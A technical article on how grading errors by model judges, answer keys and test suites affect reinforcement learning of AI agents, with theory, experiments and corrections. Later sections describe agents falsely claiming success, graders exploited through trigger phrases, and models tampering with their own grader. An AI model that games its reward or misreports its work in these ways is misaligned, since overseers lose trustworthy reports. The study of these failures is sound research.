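Because so few of the 106 runs succeeded, nearly four in five of the original WebVoyager judge's success labels there were wrong.

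The wording of the prompt can affect a grader's errors as much as the choice of model. *CUARewardBench* tested the same models with two published prompts. Under one, the grader must describe each screenshot and then decide whether the agent completed the task. Under the other, it must also find redundant steps, identify the first error and suggest a correct action.

| Model | Prompt | False positives | False negatives | Youden's J |
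|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | Describe and decide | 29.3% | 7.2% | 0.64 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | Look for faults as well | 16.5% | 23.0% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Describe and decide | 34.8% | 19.4% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Look for faults as well | 18.0% | 30.9% | 0.51 |

Asking both models to look for faults made them harsher but barely changed how well they told successes from failures. The Youtu-Agent team argues that the extra questions lead a judge to reject successful runs over minor imperfections.

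A judge's error rates also depend on the evidence it is given. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a judge with a short prompt they wrote. With only the final screenshot, it rejected 17.9% of the successful runs. With up to 48 screenshots, enough to cover nearly every run in full, it rejected 4.9%. It accepted about 14% of the failed runs in both cases, so the extra screenshots helped it recognise successes but not failures. With an older method, which uses a different prompt and adds a text description of the screen to the final screenshot, the same model rejected 38.1% of the successes and accepted 7.3% of the failures.

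One of Wang and colleagues' main findings is that judges based on GPT-5-mini are mostly harsh and judges based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B mostly lenient. That finding comes from runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. The judges had rejected a success in 30 of the 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, and accepted a failure in 71 of the 78 with the Qwen model. But GPT-5-mini leans lenient with the short prompt, and it also did in Sun and colleagues' test, where it accepted 19.8% of failures and rejected 6.2% of successes. Over all 30 combinations of method and model, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and GPT-5-mini was in both the worst combination and the second best. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model, prompt and evidence that will do the grading.

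### Which failed runs judges accept

A judge's false-positive rate also depends on whose runs it sees. Among the four agents in Wang and colleagues' study, the one that used GPT-5-mini succeeded most often. Judges that used the same model accepted 23.3% of that agent's failed runs, compared with 8.7% of the other agents' failures. This looks like favouritism, but judges that used other models showed nearly the same gap. The GPT-5-mini judges' gap was larger by only 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to 7.8. (With the short prompt alone the excess was 11.0 points, but that estimate rests on 56 failed runs and its interval reaches down to 0.8.)

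The more likely reason is that a capable agent's failures look more like successes. When a capable agent fails, it has usually come close to the goal but missed a detail, while a weak agent may never open the right application. A false-positive rate measured on a weak agent's runs can therefore be too low for a stronger agent.

Long runs are harder to judge than short ones. Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges on runs from OSWorld. For runs longer than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57. They attribute this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, too few to confirm everything a long task required. The actual false-positive rates are probably lower, because the reference labels came from OSWorld's checking programs. If a program wrongly rejected a run that a judge accepted, the judge's correct verdict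 counts as a false positive.

On the hard runs, judges most often caught failures that came from poor planning, which tends to be visible in the agent's written reasoning. They less often caught failures in which the agent misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place. Windows runs were the hardest to judge and phone runs the easiest.

Most of these errors are systematic, since different judges tend to fail on the same runs. The best judges in the study agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone. Some errors are random. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same input with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. Such changes mostly cancel out when the verdicts are used to compare agents, but in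 training each label affects the update for its own run.

### Why judges misread runs

Wang and colleagues took the runs that most methods misjudged and classified each one by the cause of the error. Two people who independently classified a sample of 30 agreed on 29.

| Cause | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Successes rejected* | | | |
| Too much weight on the last screen | The agent created the folder, then went to another screen | 12 | 1 |
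| Unfamiliar form of success | The task was to start a chat, but the judges expected a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Change not visible | The agent added songs to a queue but never opened the queue | 7 | 1 |
| No confirmation on screen | No screenshot showed the account switching to private | 2 | 1 |
| *Failures accepted* | | | |
| Missed condition | The task asked for the nearest car park, and the judges accepted any car park | 5 | 27 |
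| Partial completion | The agent typed the note but did not save it | 5 | 27 |
| Superficial resemblance | The final screen looked like the right one but was not | 8 | 17 |

Most of the rejected successes involve evidence missing from the final screen or from all the screenshots. In most of the accepted failures, the judge did not check the evidence against every part of the instruction. This fits the GPT-5-mini result above, where more screenshots reduced false negatives but left false positives unchanged. A developer who wants fewer false positives probably needs to make the judge check each requirement separately, as the Universal Verifier does with its rubric.

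Better evidence and closer checking would still leave other errors. The Youtu-Agent team examined 53 mistakes by GLM-4.5V-106B, the best single model in *CUARewardBench*, using the prompt that asks for faults:

- In 19 cases the model had the right facts but reasoned badly. One agent correctly set the decimal separator to a comma, and the judge first acknowledged this and then reversed its conclusion.
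- In 16 cases it misread a screenshot. It passed a run in which the agent had struck through a line of text except for the last few characters.
- In nine cases it misunderstood an action, for example by missing that the agent had clicked "OK" in a dialog box. With this prompt, the judge has to infer the actions by comparing screenshots.
- In eight cases it did not know the software well enough. A user wanted larger text and the agent magnified the whole screen, which is a different setting in Ubuntu.
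- In one case the screenshots could not settle the question. The task was to compress an image to under 600 KB, and no screen showed the file size.

Judges may also err because they rely too much on the agent's own account of what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a page instead of the second item in the second row. It described the item as the correct one, and the judge accepted the description.

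Sun and colleagues tested how much judges depend on the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Removing this text from the input changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5% to 7% of the verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge was run twice. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges accept failed runs that end with a confident claim of success because they rely on the agent's text.

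The experiment supports only part of that explanation. The text strongly affected the verdict, but judges were also more accurate when they saw it. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so the record of actions holds much of the useful information. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the judges' errors by type. In about two thirds of them, the judge had accepted an incomplete task. This cannot have been the most common error for GPT-5.2, although they say it was for every judge. Based on their error rates, GPT-5.2 rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted about 45 failed ones.

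### Answer keys, state checks and test suites

The checking programs in Lù and colleagues' study lean the opposite way from the judges. Their precision was 83.8%, higher than that of any judge, but their recall was only 55.9%. On the WebArena runs, they accepted about 9% of the failures and rejected about 46% of the successes. Many of these programs reject a correct answer in other words, as in the national park task. (If the experts passed too many runs, some of these rejections were correct.)

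The effect on measured success is large, and it differs between agents:

| Agent on WebArena | Success rate by experts | By GPT-4o judge | By checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the programs put it four points behind. The programs cut GPT-4o's success rate by about two fifths and Qwen2.5-VL's by about a ninth. Random rejections would have lowered each agent's rate by about the same proportion and so would rarely have changed the order, which suggests that the programs penalise something in how particular agents work or phrase their answers. The judge also put Qwen2.5-VL slightly ahead, but it did so by accepting far too many of Qwen2.5-VL's runs.

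Programs that inspect the state of the device are less affected by wording. AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, comes with programs that check, for example, whether a file exists or a setting has changed. Wang and colleagues compared them with human labels on 205 runs and found a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 87.2%, which works out to one of 127 failures accepted and 10 of 78 successes rejected. These programs still err more on the harsh side, but they are far more accurate than WebArena's.

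A check that requires something the task does not, such as an exact phrase, is harsh and rejects some successes, while one that omits something the task requires is lenient and accepts some failures. Answer keys are usually harsh, because they accept only one form of an answer that could take many.

A test suite for code is usually too lenient. It checks the program on a limited number of inputs, so a faulty program passes if none of them triggers the fault. A correct program fails only if a test is wrong. If a fault affects 5% of possible inputs and the tests use random inputs, the faulty program has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten tests and about a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred. Real tests are not random, and a good author aims them at likely faults, but can miss faults they didn't think of.

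The direction of the errors also depends on who writes the check and what they base it on. Someone who writes tests from a single reference program may copy details that the task never specified, such as the wording of an error message, and the tests will reject correct programs that differ in those details. An agent that tests its own code can misread the task the same way when writing the code and the tests, so the wrong program passes. A single test suite can make both kinds of error, rejecting a correct program because its error message is worded differently and accepting a faulty one because no test covers an empty file.

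## Random grading errors and how to correct for them

Random errors depend only on whether the agent actually succeeded, so it cannot learn to cause or avoid them. In theory, as long as the grader accepts successes more often than failures, training moves the agent in the right direction, and the errors mainly slow training down. Experiments with deliberately flipped labels mostly support this, at least for strong models. But the theory assumes that errors depend only on actual success, that error rates stay fixed, and that some runs succeed, and each assumption can fail in practice.

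### Why J sets the direction of learning

Let $a$ be the grader's false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate. A failed run earns a reward of 1 with probability $a$, and a successful run earns it with probability $1-b$. If $r^*$ is 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, both cases fit into one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, failures earn 0.1 on average and successes earn 0.7, a difference of 0.6, which is J.

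GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward. This removes $a$, because every run receives it whether or not it succeeded. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the average advantage of a successful run exceeds that of a failed run by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of runs the grader accepts. If $p$ is the share of runs that truly fail, then $q = a + J(1-p)$.

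Rad and colleagues use this gap to work out how $p$ changes during training on one task:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ reflects the need for both kinds of run, since GRPO learns by comparing them. The other appears because a given change in the log-odds of failure moves the probability very little when it is already close to 0 or 1. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

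- If J is above zero, the share of failed runs falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the labels give no direction and the share does not change on average.
- If J is below zero, the share of failed runs rises towards one.

Rad and colleagues extend the model to include many ways of succeeding and many ways of failing. How the runs are distributed among these ways affects the speed of learning but not its direction.

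They estimate that a grader with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many updates as a perfect grader. Their equation implies that this holds only when about half of the runs succeed. The noise also changes $\sigma$, and the effect is large when successes are rare. The table gives learning speed as a share of the speed with perfect labels, assuming large groups. The middle column is for the grader in the earlier worked example.

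| Runs that truly succeed | 10% false positives, no false negatives (J = 0.9) | 25% false positives, 25% false negatives (J = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 56% | 24% |
| 1% | 29% | 11% |

When only 1% of runs succeed, most of the variation in the labels comes from mistakes. Dividing by their standard deviation then shrinks the advantage of the real successes. A developer who knows only J will therefore underestimate how much random errors slow an agent's learning on tasks it rarely completes.

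Errors also slow the end of training. With perfect labels, the failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the amount of training. If the grader rejects any successes at random, the failure rate shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. Halving it then takes twice as much total training, compared with about 1.4 times as much with perfect labels. In theory the agent still approaches perfect performance, but any real training run stops before reaching it.

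### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is known as a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty pulls the share of failures back towards its starting value $p_0$, and the agent settles at the point $p^*$ where this pull balances the reward:

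$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = -\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Because J scales the reward term but not the penalty, noisier labels leave the agent closer to where it started, however long it trains. For example, if the starting model succeeds 20% of the time and $\eta$ is ten times $\beta$, the agent settles at about 87% success with perfect labels, but at about 69% when the false positive and false negative rates are both 25%.

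The same pull limits the damage from a misleading grader. If J is negative, the agent becomes worse than the starting model but still succeeds sometimes.

This effect may explain some of the largest losses researchers have found with random errors. Gupta and Joshi review experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), who flipped labels independently and saw accuracy fall by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Training used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, so both the lower balance point and the slower learning would reduce the final score. It also omitted clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy with noisy labels by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training method.

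### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's results as ground truth and flipped them at chosen rates. They trained for 1,410 updates, with eight attempts per group and no KL penalty. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the trained model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five training runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

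| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% or 70% | 70% or 0% | 16.0% or 14.6% | +3.2 or +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as the equation predicts, and above zero the gain grows roughly in proportion to J, although the two mixes of errors at J = 0.3 gave somewhat different results. But at J = −0.1 the model got worse much faster than the equation predicts. Speed in the equation depends on the size of J, so a J of −0.1 should do damage slowly, yet the model's performance fell by more than it rose with a perfect grader's labels. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it wrote longer answers that exceeded the length limit. The training software gives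 such answers no reward, which would add false negatives and push J further down.

The experiment also does not show whether noisy labels lead to the same final performance as clean ones. After two passes over the data, the models with J = 0.3 were still about five or six points behind the model with perfect labels, and training did not continue long enough to show whether they would catch up.

Much heavier noise did surprisingly little harm in mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that compares each run with a learned prediction of its reward instead of with other runs in a group. They flipped the reward of every answer for a randomly chosen 40% of questions. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from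 about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct labels. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for 50% of questions, where J is zero.

A J of 0.2 should have made learning about five times slower, but the model still improved quickly. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for phrases such as "first, I need to", and its score peaked at 70.21% before declining. Most of the improvement from 5% to 72% may therefore have needed very little information about which answers were right. The labels did contribute something, since training failed when 50% of them were flipped, but the results support the theory less strongly than the headline figures suggest.

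*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) repeated the test on code with several random seeds. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a group of 16 attempts per problem, and flipped all the test results of a group at once. The score is the average share of unit tests passed on 90 held-out problems, minus a small penalty for answers without a code block. The model scored 48.7% before training.

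| Groups flipped | J | Best score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

These are the best scores from each training run, which can make noisy training look better than it is, but averages over two fixed late checkpoints show a similar pattern up to 30% noise. At 50% noise, the model still improved on its starting score. The noise didn't change the penalty for a missing code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

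The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they occur together within a group. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability $f$, the expected advantage is $(1-f) - f = 1-2f = J$ times the correct one. Flipping each run's reward separately also adds variation within the group, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation, which shrinks the expected advantage further. For a task with 90% success and 10% flips, whole-group flips leave 80% of the correct signal and separate flips leave about 62%.

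The results of Plesner and colleagues support the same conclusion. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B finished at 88.3% with whole-group flips and 86.3% with separate flips, compared with 88.4% without noise. GLM4 9B, another language model, finished at 89.5% with whole-group flips, 83.5% with separate flips and 88.4% without noise. Each figure for separate flips comes from only one or two training runs. Still, these results contradict Lv and colleagues, who flipped whole questions because they expected separate flips to have little effect on final performance.

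These experiments all used tasks that a model answers in a single response. An agent's run has many more steps, and an early mistake can change everything that follows. The equation treats a whole run as one choice, so it applies to agents in principle, but experiments that flip the labels on long runs would test this better.

### Errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues drew new label flips each time a problem came up, so a problem with wrong labels in one pass would usually have correct ones in the next. Many real grading errors persist from one pass to the next. A program with a wrong stored answer makes the same mistake every time, and a judge repeats most of its verdicts, as Sun and colleagues found when they had judges grade the same runs again.

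Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, criticise random flips on this ground and test persistent errors instead. They started with a published set of mathematics problems whose answers had been replaced with supposedly wrong ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 16.4% of cases, the replacement was right, because the problem had more than one correct answer or the software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed those cases and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

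A model trained with every label wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (two American mathematics competitions). It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

The equation shows why these labels are worse than random ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one common wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the key contains the common wrong answer, the grader rejects every success and accepts two thirds of the failures, so J is −0.67 for that question. If 10% of questions have such keys and the rest are correct, the average J is still about 0.83. Training makes the common wrong answer more frequent each time an affected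 question comes up, even though the average looks healthy.

The training reward doesn't show that labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang found that the model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because the wrong labels matched answers it already tended to give.

Yet even with every label wrong, and so a negative J on the training questions, the model still beat its starting point when given one attempt per problem, though it did worse when given several. Habits such as boxing the answer carry over to other problems, but learning a wrong answer to one question does not teach the model a general method for being wrong. The equation describes one task at a time and does not predict what carries over to others.

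Other work with the same kind of label finds large differences between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the wrong label was the model's most frequent wrong answer among 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the labels were wrong. Llama models often earned high training rewards but did poorly on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates "inactive" wrong labels, which only waste data, from "active" ones, which training reinforces. This difference also matters for agents. If an agent remembers a company's former chief executive as the current one and the answer key is equally out of date, training rewards the agent for not looking the name up.

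Human errors do similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query, and found errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These errors depend on the question, so their overall rate would not have been enough to predict the drop in accuracy.

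### Too few successes, or error rates that move

When an agent succeeds in 1% of its runs, 92% of groups of eight contain no success to reinforce, but a grader with false positives will still reward some of the runs. Because the mistakes are random, these rewards favour no particular kind of failure on average, but each one changes the agent. In Rad and colleagues' model, larger groups reduce the random part of the updates. This part doesn't shrink with J in the same way as the useful signal, so it can obscure a weak signal.

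This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Llama did much worse than Qwen even with correct labels, so it had fewer successes to learn from. PPO also keeps updating on a flipped question when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO ignores a group whose rewards are all the same. The training had no KL penalty to stop these changes from accumulating.

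Llama's collapse in mathematics is an exception to the theory, but its training may be fragile for reasons other than noise. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments on code, its score also fell when the labels were correct, from a peak of 65.8% to 50.5%. With 10% of groups flipped, it peaked at 65.1% and finished at 54.2%.

Changing error rates are less of a problem in principle. The equation holds at each moment with the current value of J, so the agent keeps improving as long as J stays positive. But J can fall as the agent improves, because a capable agent's failures tend to look more like successes. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that checks answers without a reference. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. At 17%, J is negative if the checker also rejects more than 17% of correct answers.

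When the false-positive rate rises because the agent has found an exploitable error, the error is not random, and training favours the failures that the grader accepts.

### Gains from random rewards

If the labels are unrelated to success, J is zero and training should not help. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports gains of 15 to 20 points or more on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random or incorrect rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points and correct ones by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

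One explanation for the gains is clipping. Rad and colleagues' equation omits clipping because its effect is tiny when each update is small. But when J is zero, the equation's main term disappears, and a small bias from clipping could be all that remains. Supporters of this explanation argue that the bias amplified the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in code, which happened to help with mathematics. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey finds the clipping bias too small to provide a signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model.

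Others reply that the test was contaminated, meaning the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards might therefore have helped the model recall answers without improving its reasoning.

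Contamination probably explains a large part of the gains from random rewards, but perhaps not all of them. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models can also gain from random rewards on some other kinds of reasoning task, if they are already good at those tasks. It argues that this prior ability matters more than contamination alone.

Training on random answers left Zhu and Kang's model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting accuracy. This result doesn't settle the matter, because a random answer key is different from a random reward. If the key for a problem is a random whole number, a correct answer almost never earns a reward, while a wrong answer occasionally does by luck. In a group of 16, a single lucky answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible. With such a key, J is slightly below zero, so the theory predicts a decline.

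None of the proposed explanations requires the random labels to contain information about success. The puzzle therefore casts more doubt on how researchers test the equation than on the equation itself. An agent's improvement after training does not show that its grader was good. Training a second agent on random labels would show how much of the gain came from something other than accurate grading.

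### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a developer can choose rewards that are right on average. Solving the first equation for true success gives

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. An accepted run gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected run gets −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. Successful runs then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and failed runs average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0, as they would with perfect labels.

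The correction does not fix individual labels. A failed run that the grader accepts now gets a reward of 1.5 instead of 1. These errors grow as J shrinks, and at J = 0.2 the rewards for accepted and rejected runs differ by 5.

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025) calls this the backward correction. Its forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It reweights the updates so that their average points in the direction clean labels would give. For example, it can weight accepted runs by $b$ and rejected runs by $-(1-b)$. The average weight is then $(1-b)b - b(1-b) = 0$ for successful runs and $-J$ for failed runs, so the agent learns by avoiding failures.

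The table shows how much corrections have helped in mathematics. Its figures for Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Study | Source of the errors | Result of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Added rejections that depend on the format of the answer | 31.2 with the forward correction, 20.4 without |
| Cai and colleagues | Real graders | 1.2 to 2.8 points better than a rule-based reward |
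| El Mansouri and colleagues | Reward models | Up to 6.7 points better |
| Zhu and Kang | Half the labels replaced with the model's own wrong answers | About the same as uncorrected GRPO, and over 3 points below clean labels on MATH-500 |

In Zhu and Kang's test, the forward correction failed even though they gave it the true error rates. The theory predicts this, because those rates are averages over all questions. The labels were right on half of the questions and reversed on the rest, so no fixed rewards for "accept" and "reject" could work for both halves.

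### When a fixed correction can make a difference

The backward correction has no effect if it is applied before GRPO's normalisation. It subtracts the same number from every reward and divides the results by another, and the normalisation cancels both changes. In the earlier group of eight with two accepted runs, the corrected rewards of 1.5 and −0.17 give the same advantages as the original rewards of 1 and 0, which were +1.73 and −0.58.

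Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. avoid this by correcting after the normalisation, but the objection still partly applies. The forward weights above differ by exactly 1, so they equal the original label minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update, but it changes the updates from small groups. If the grader rejects all eight runs, GRPO learns nothing from them, whereas training with these weights would make all eight less likely. That could help or hurt, depending on whether the runs really failed, and any benefit would be separate from removing the grader's bias.

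Correction makes more sense when error rates differ between tasks, but only with some training methods. GRPO compares runs at the same task and rescales their rewards, so a separate correction for each task also cancels. In a method that doesn't rescale the rewards for each task, a task with a J of 0.3 gives a third as much signal as one with a J of 0.9. Correction makes the two signals equal on average, but it also triples the size of the random mistakes on the noisier task. A developer might reasonably skip it so that the agent learns more from the tasks with better labels.

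A correction could have more effect if error rates differed between runs at the same task, for example because the grader rejects one answer format more often than another. The correction would then need a separate error rate for each format. Using separate rates would change how the runs in a group compare with one another, so normalisation would not cancel the correction.

### A correction for computer-use agents

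Sumyk and Kosovan tried the backward correction on UI-TARS, an existing agent that operates desktop computers. They trained it with PPO, using Qwen2-VL-7B as the judge of the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's errors on each system. They then trained either one agent for all three systems or a separate agent for each. The table gives success rates on three public sets of tasks, one for each system.

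| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, original labels | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, original labels | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The original labels are interesting in their own right. On Linux, the judge accepted about 25% of failed runs and rejected about 52% of successful ones, so J was only about 0.23. Training on its uncorrected verdicts still raised success on OSWorld from 28.3% to 41.8% with a separate agent. This is a rare result from real computer-use runs, and it fits the prediction that a poor but informative grader can improve an agent. (Sumyk and Kosovan's conclusion says that original labels slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but their own results show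 a gain.)

The correction beat the original labels in all six comparisons. With separate agents, it added 5.4, 8.5 and 1.4 points, an average of 5.1. With one shared agent, it added 1.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, an average of 1.6. If the objection were right, the shared agent should have gained more, because its error rates differed between systems and the correction could account for those differences. Each separate agent had only one pair of error rates, so its correction just shifted and rescaled the reward.

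The Linux result is also hard to explain by the removal of bias. The correction there was large, giving an accepted run a value of about +3.3 and a rejected run about −1.1, yet the gain on OSWorld was the smallest of the three for separate agents.

Shifting and rescaling the reward can affect PPO in practice, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge. For example, a larger reward can act like a larger step size. Their method also discounts the final reward by the length of the run, so the shift varies with run length. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the penalty for a rejection on Linux would be 0.97 after 15 steps but only 0.68 after 50, which gives the agent an incentive to fail slowly. Under the original labels, a rejected run gets zero regardless of length.

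Chance could also explain the result, since Sumyk and Kosovan report no repeated training runs. Repeating the comparison with several seeds and adding an agent whose original rewards are multiplied by 1/J would show whether the measured error rates matter or only the scale of the reward does. Until then, the study is better evidence for training on an imperfect judge than for correcting its labels.

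## Lenient graders: when failed runs are rewarded

Random false positives mostly cancel out over many updates. But if a false positive depends on something the agent does, such as using a certain phrase, the grader keeps rewarding the same behaviour. The agent then does it more often, so the grader makes more mistakes, and those mistakes strengthen the behaviour. Through this loop, a grader that had almost no false positives at first can end up accepting everything.

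### How a rare mistake spreads

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20% of its ordinary runs. In a few other runs it claims success without doing the work, and the grader always accepts these claims but makes no other mistakes. An ordinary run then earns an average reward of 0.2 and a run with a false claim earns 1, so training reinforces false claims. The table shows what happens as they become more common, assuming ordinary runs still succeed 20% of the time.

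| Runs with the false announcement | Average reward | True success | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | 19.8% | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 18% | 12% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 10% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 2% | 92% | 0.08 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table while true success falls. J stays above zero throughout, which would mean that the agent improves if the errors were random. That rule fails here because J averages over all failed runs, so it doesn't show that one kind of failure is always rewarded. Unlike success, the announcement is within the agent's control, so the agent can learn to make it every time.

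A low starting rate gives little protection because training samples so many runs. With 256 runs per update, a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs turns up in 92% of updates. On a task the agent can't yet do, a failed run that the grader accepts is also likely to be the only rewarded run in its group, which gives it the largest possible advantage.

The agent may still avoid learning the false announcement if it gets good at the task first. Once ordinary runs succeed 95% of the time, the false announcement earns hardly more reward than honest work. This suggests that the agent is most likely to exploit the grader on tasks it finds hard. Gupta and Joshi describe this pattern in models that could tamper with their own grader, which learned to cheat most readily when honest work earned little reward.

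### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues ran the most careful test of this process. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the exact answer is always known, they could reward the models with a deliberately faulty grader and still measure true success. They trained each model for up to 500 updates with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per update and four attempts at each problem.

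Planting one error at a time led to three kinds of outcome. In a delay, true success rises more slowly than with a correct grader but ends at about the same level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| What the grader wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
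|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |

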